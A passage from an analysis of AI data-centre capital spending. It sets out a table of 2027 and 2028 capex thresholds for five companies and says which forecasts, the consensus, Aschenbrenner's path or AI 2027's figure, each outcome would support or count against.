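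Much of the spending up to 2027 pays for a one-off expansion. Once the companies have finished it, they need only replace what wears out, so annual investment would fall to less than half its 2027 level unless AI became much more productive again. The consensus forecast of a steady $1.2 trillion a year almost exactly matches the model's transformative case, so it still requires that productivity gain, even though it looks cautious beside Aschenbrenner's path. His $8 trillion for 2030 is two and a half times the investment in the model's most extreme case.

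### Totals to check in 2028 and 2029

The four larger companies will probably report their full 2027 spending in late January and early February 2028, and their 2028 spending a year later. Oracle's matching totals should come out each December. The ranges below cover all five companies and include finance leases. Their boundaries are judgements based on the conversions above.

| Five companies' capex | What it would count for or against |
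|---|---|
| 2027: under $950 billion | Strongly against Aschenbrenner's path, since reaching its 2028 level would take growth of about 70 per cent or more; also against the consensus |
| 2027: $950 billion to $1.2 trillion | Compatible with both a plateau and further growth |
| 2027: over $1.2 trillion | Against the plateau, because spending would have passed the consensus for 2028 a year early |
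| 2028: under $1.05 trillion | Against both the consensus and Aschenbrenner |
| 2028: $1.05–1.35 trillion | For the consensus and against Aschenbrenner |
| 2028: $1.35–1.6 trillion | Between the two, with the consensus too low again |
| 2028: over $1.6 trillion | For Aschenbrenner's path up to that year |

*AI 2027* has one spending figure left to check, $1 trillion for 2027, which should be compared with an estimate of worldwide spending on AI data centres. That spending is probably $800–950 billion in 2026, so the forecast would be accurate only if growth slowed to between 5 and 25 per cent. If spending reached $1.3 trillion or more, the forecast would be too low for a second year.

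Higher component prices could push spending over one of these boundaries even if the companies bought no more equipment, and a further change in how Microsoft classifies leases could bring it back under. A total within about 5 per cent of a boundary should be treated as inconclusive. Aschenbrenner's last figure can be checked in early 2031. If it is right, the five companies would have to report about $6–7 trillion of capex for 2030.
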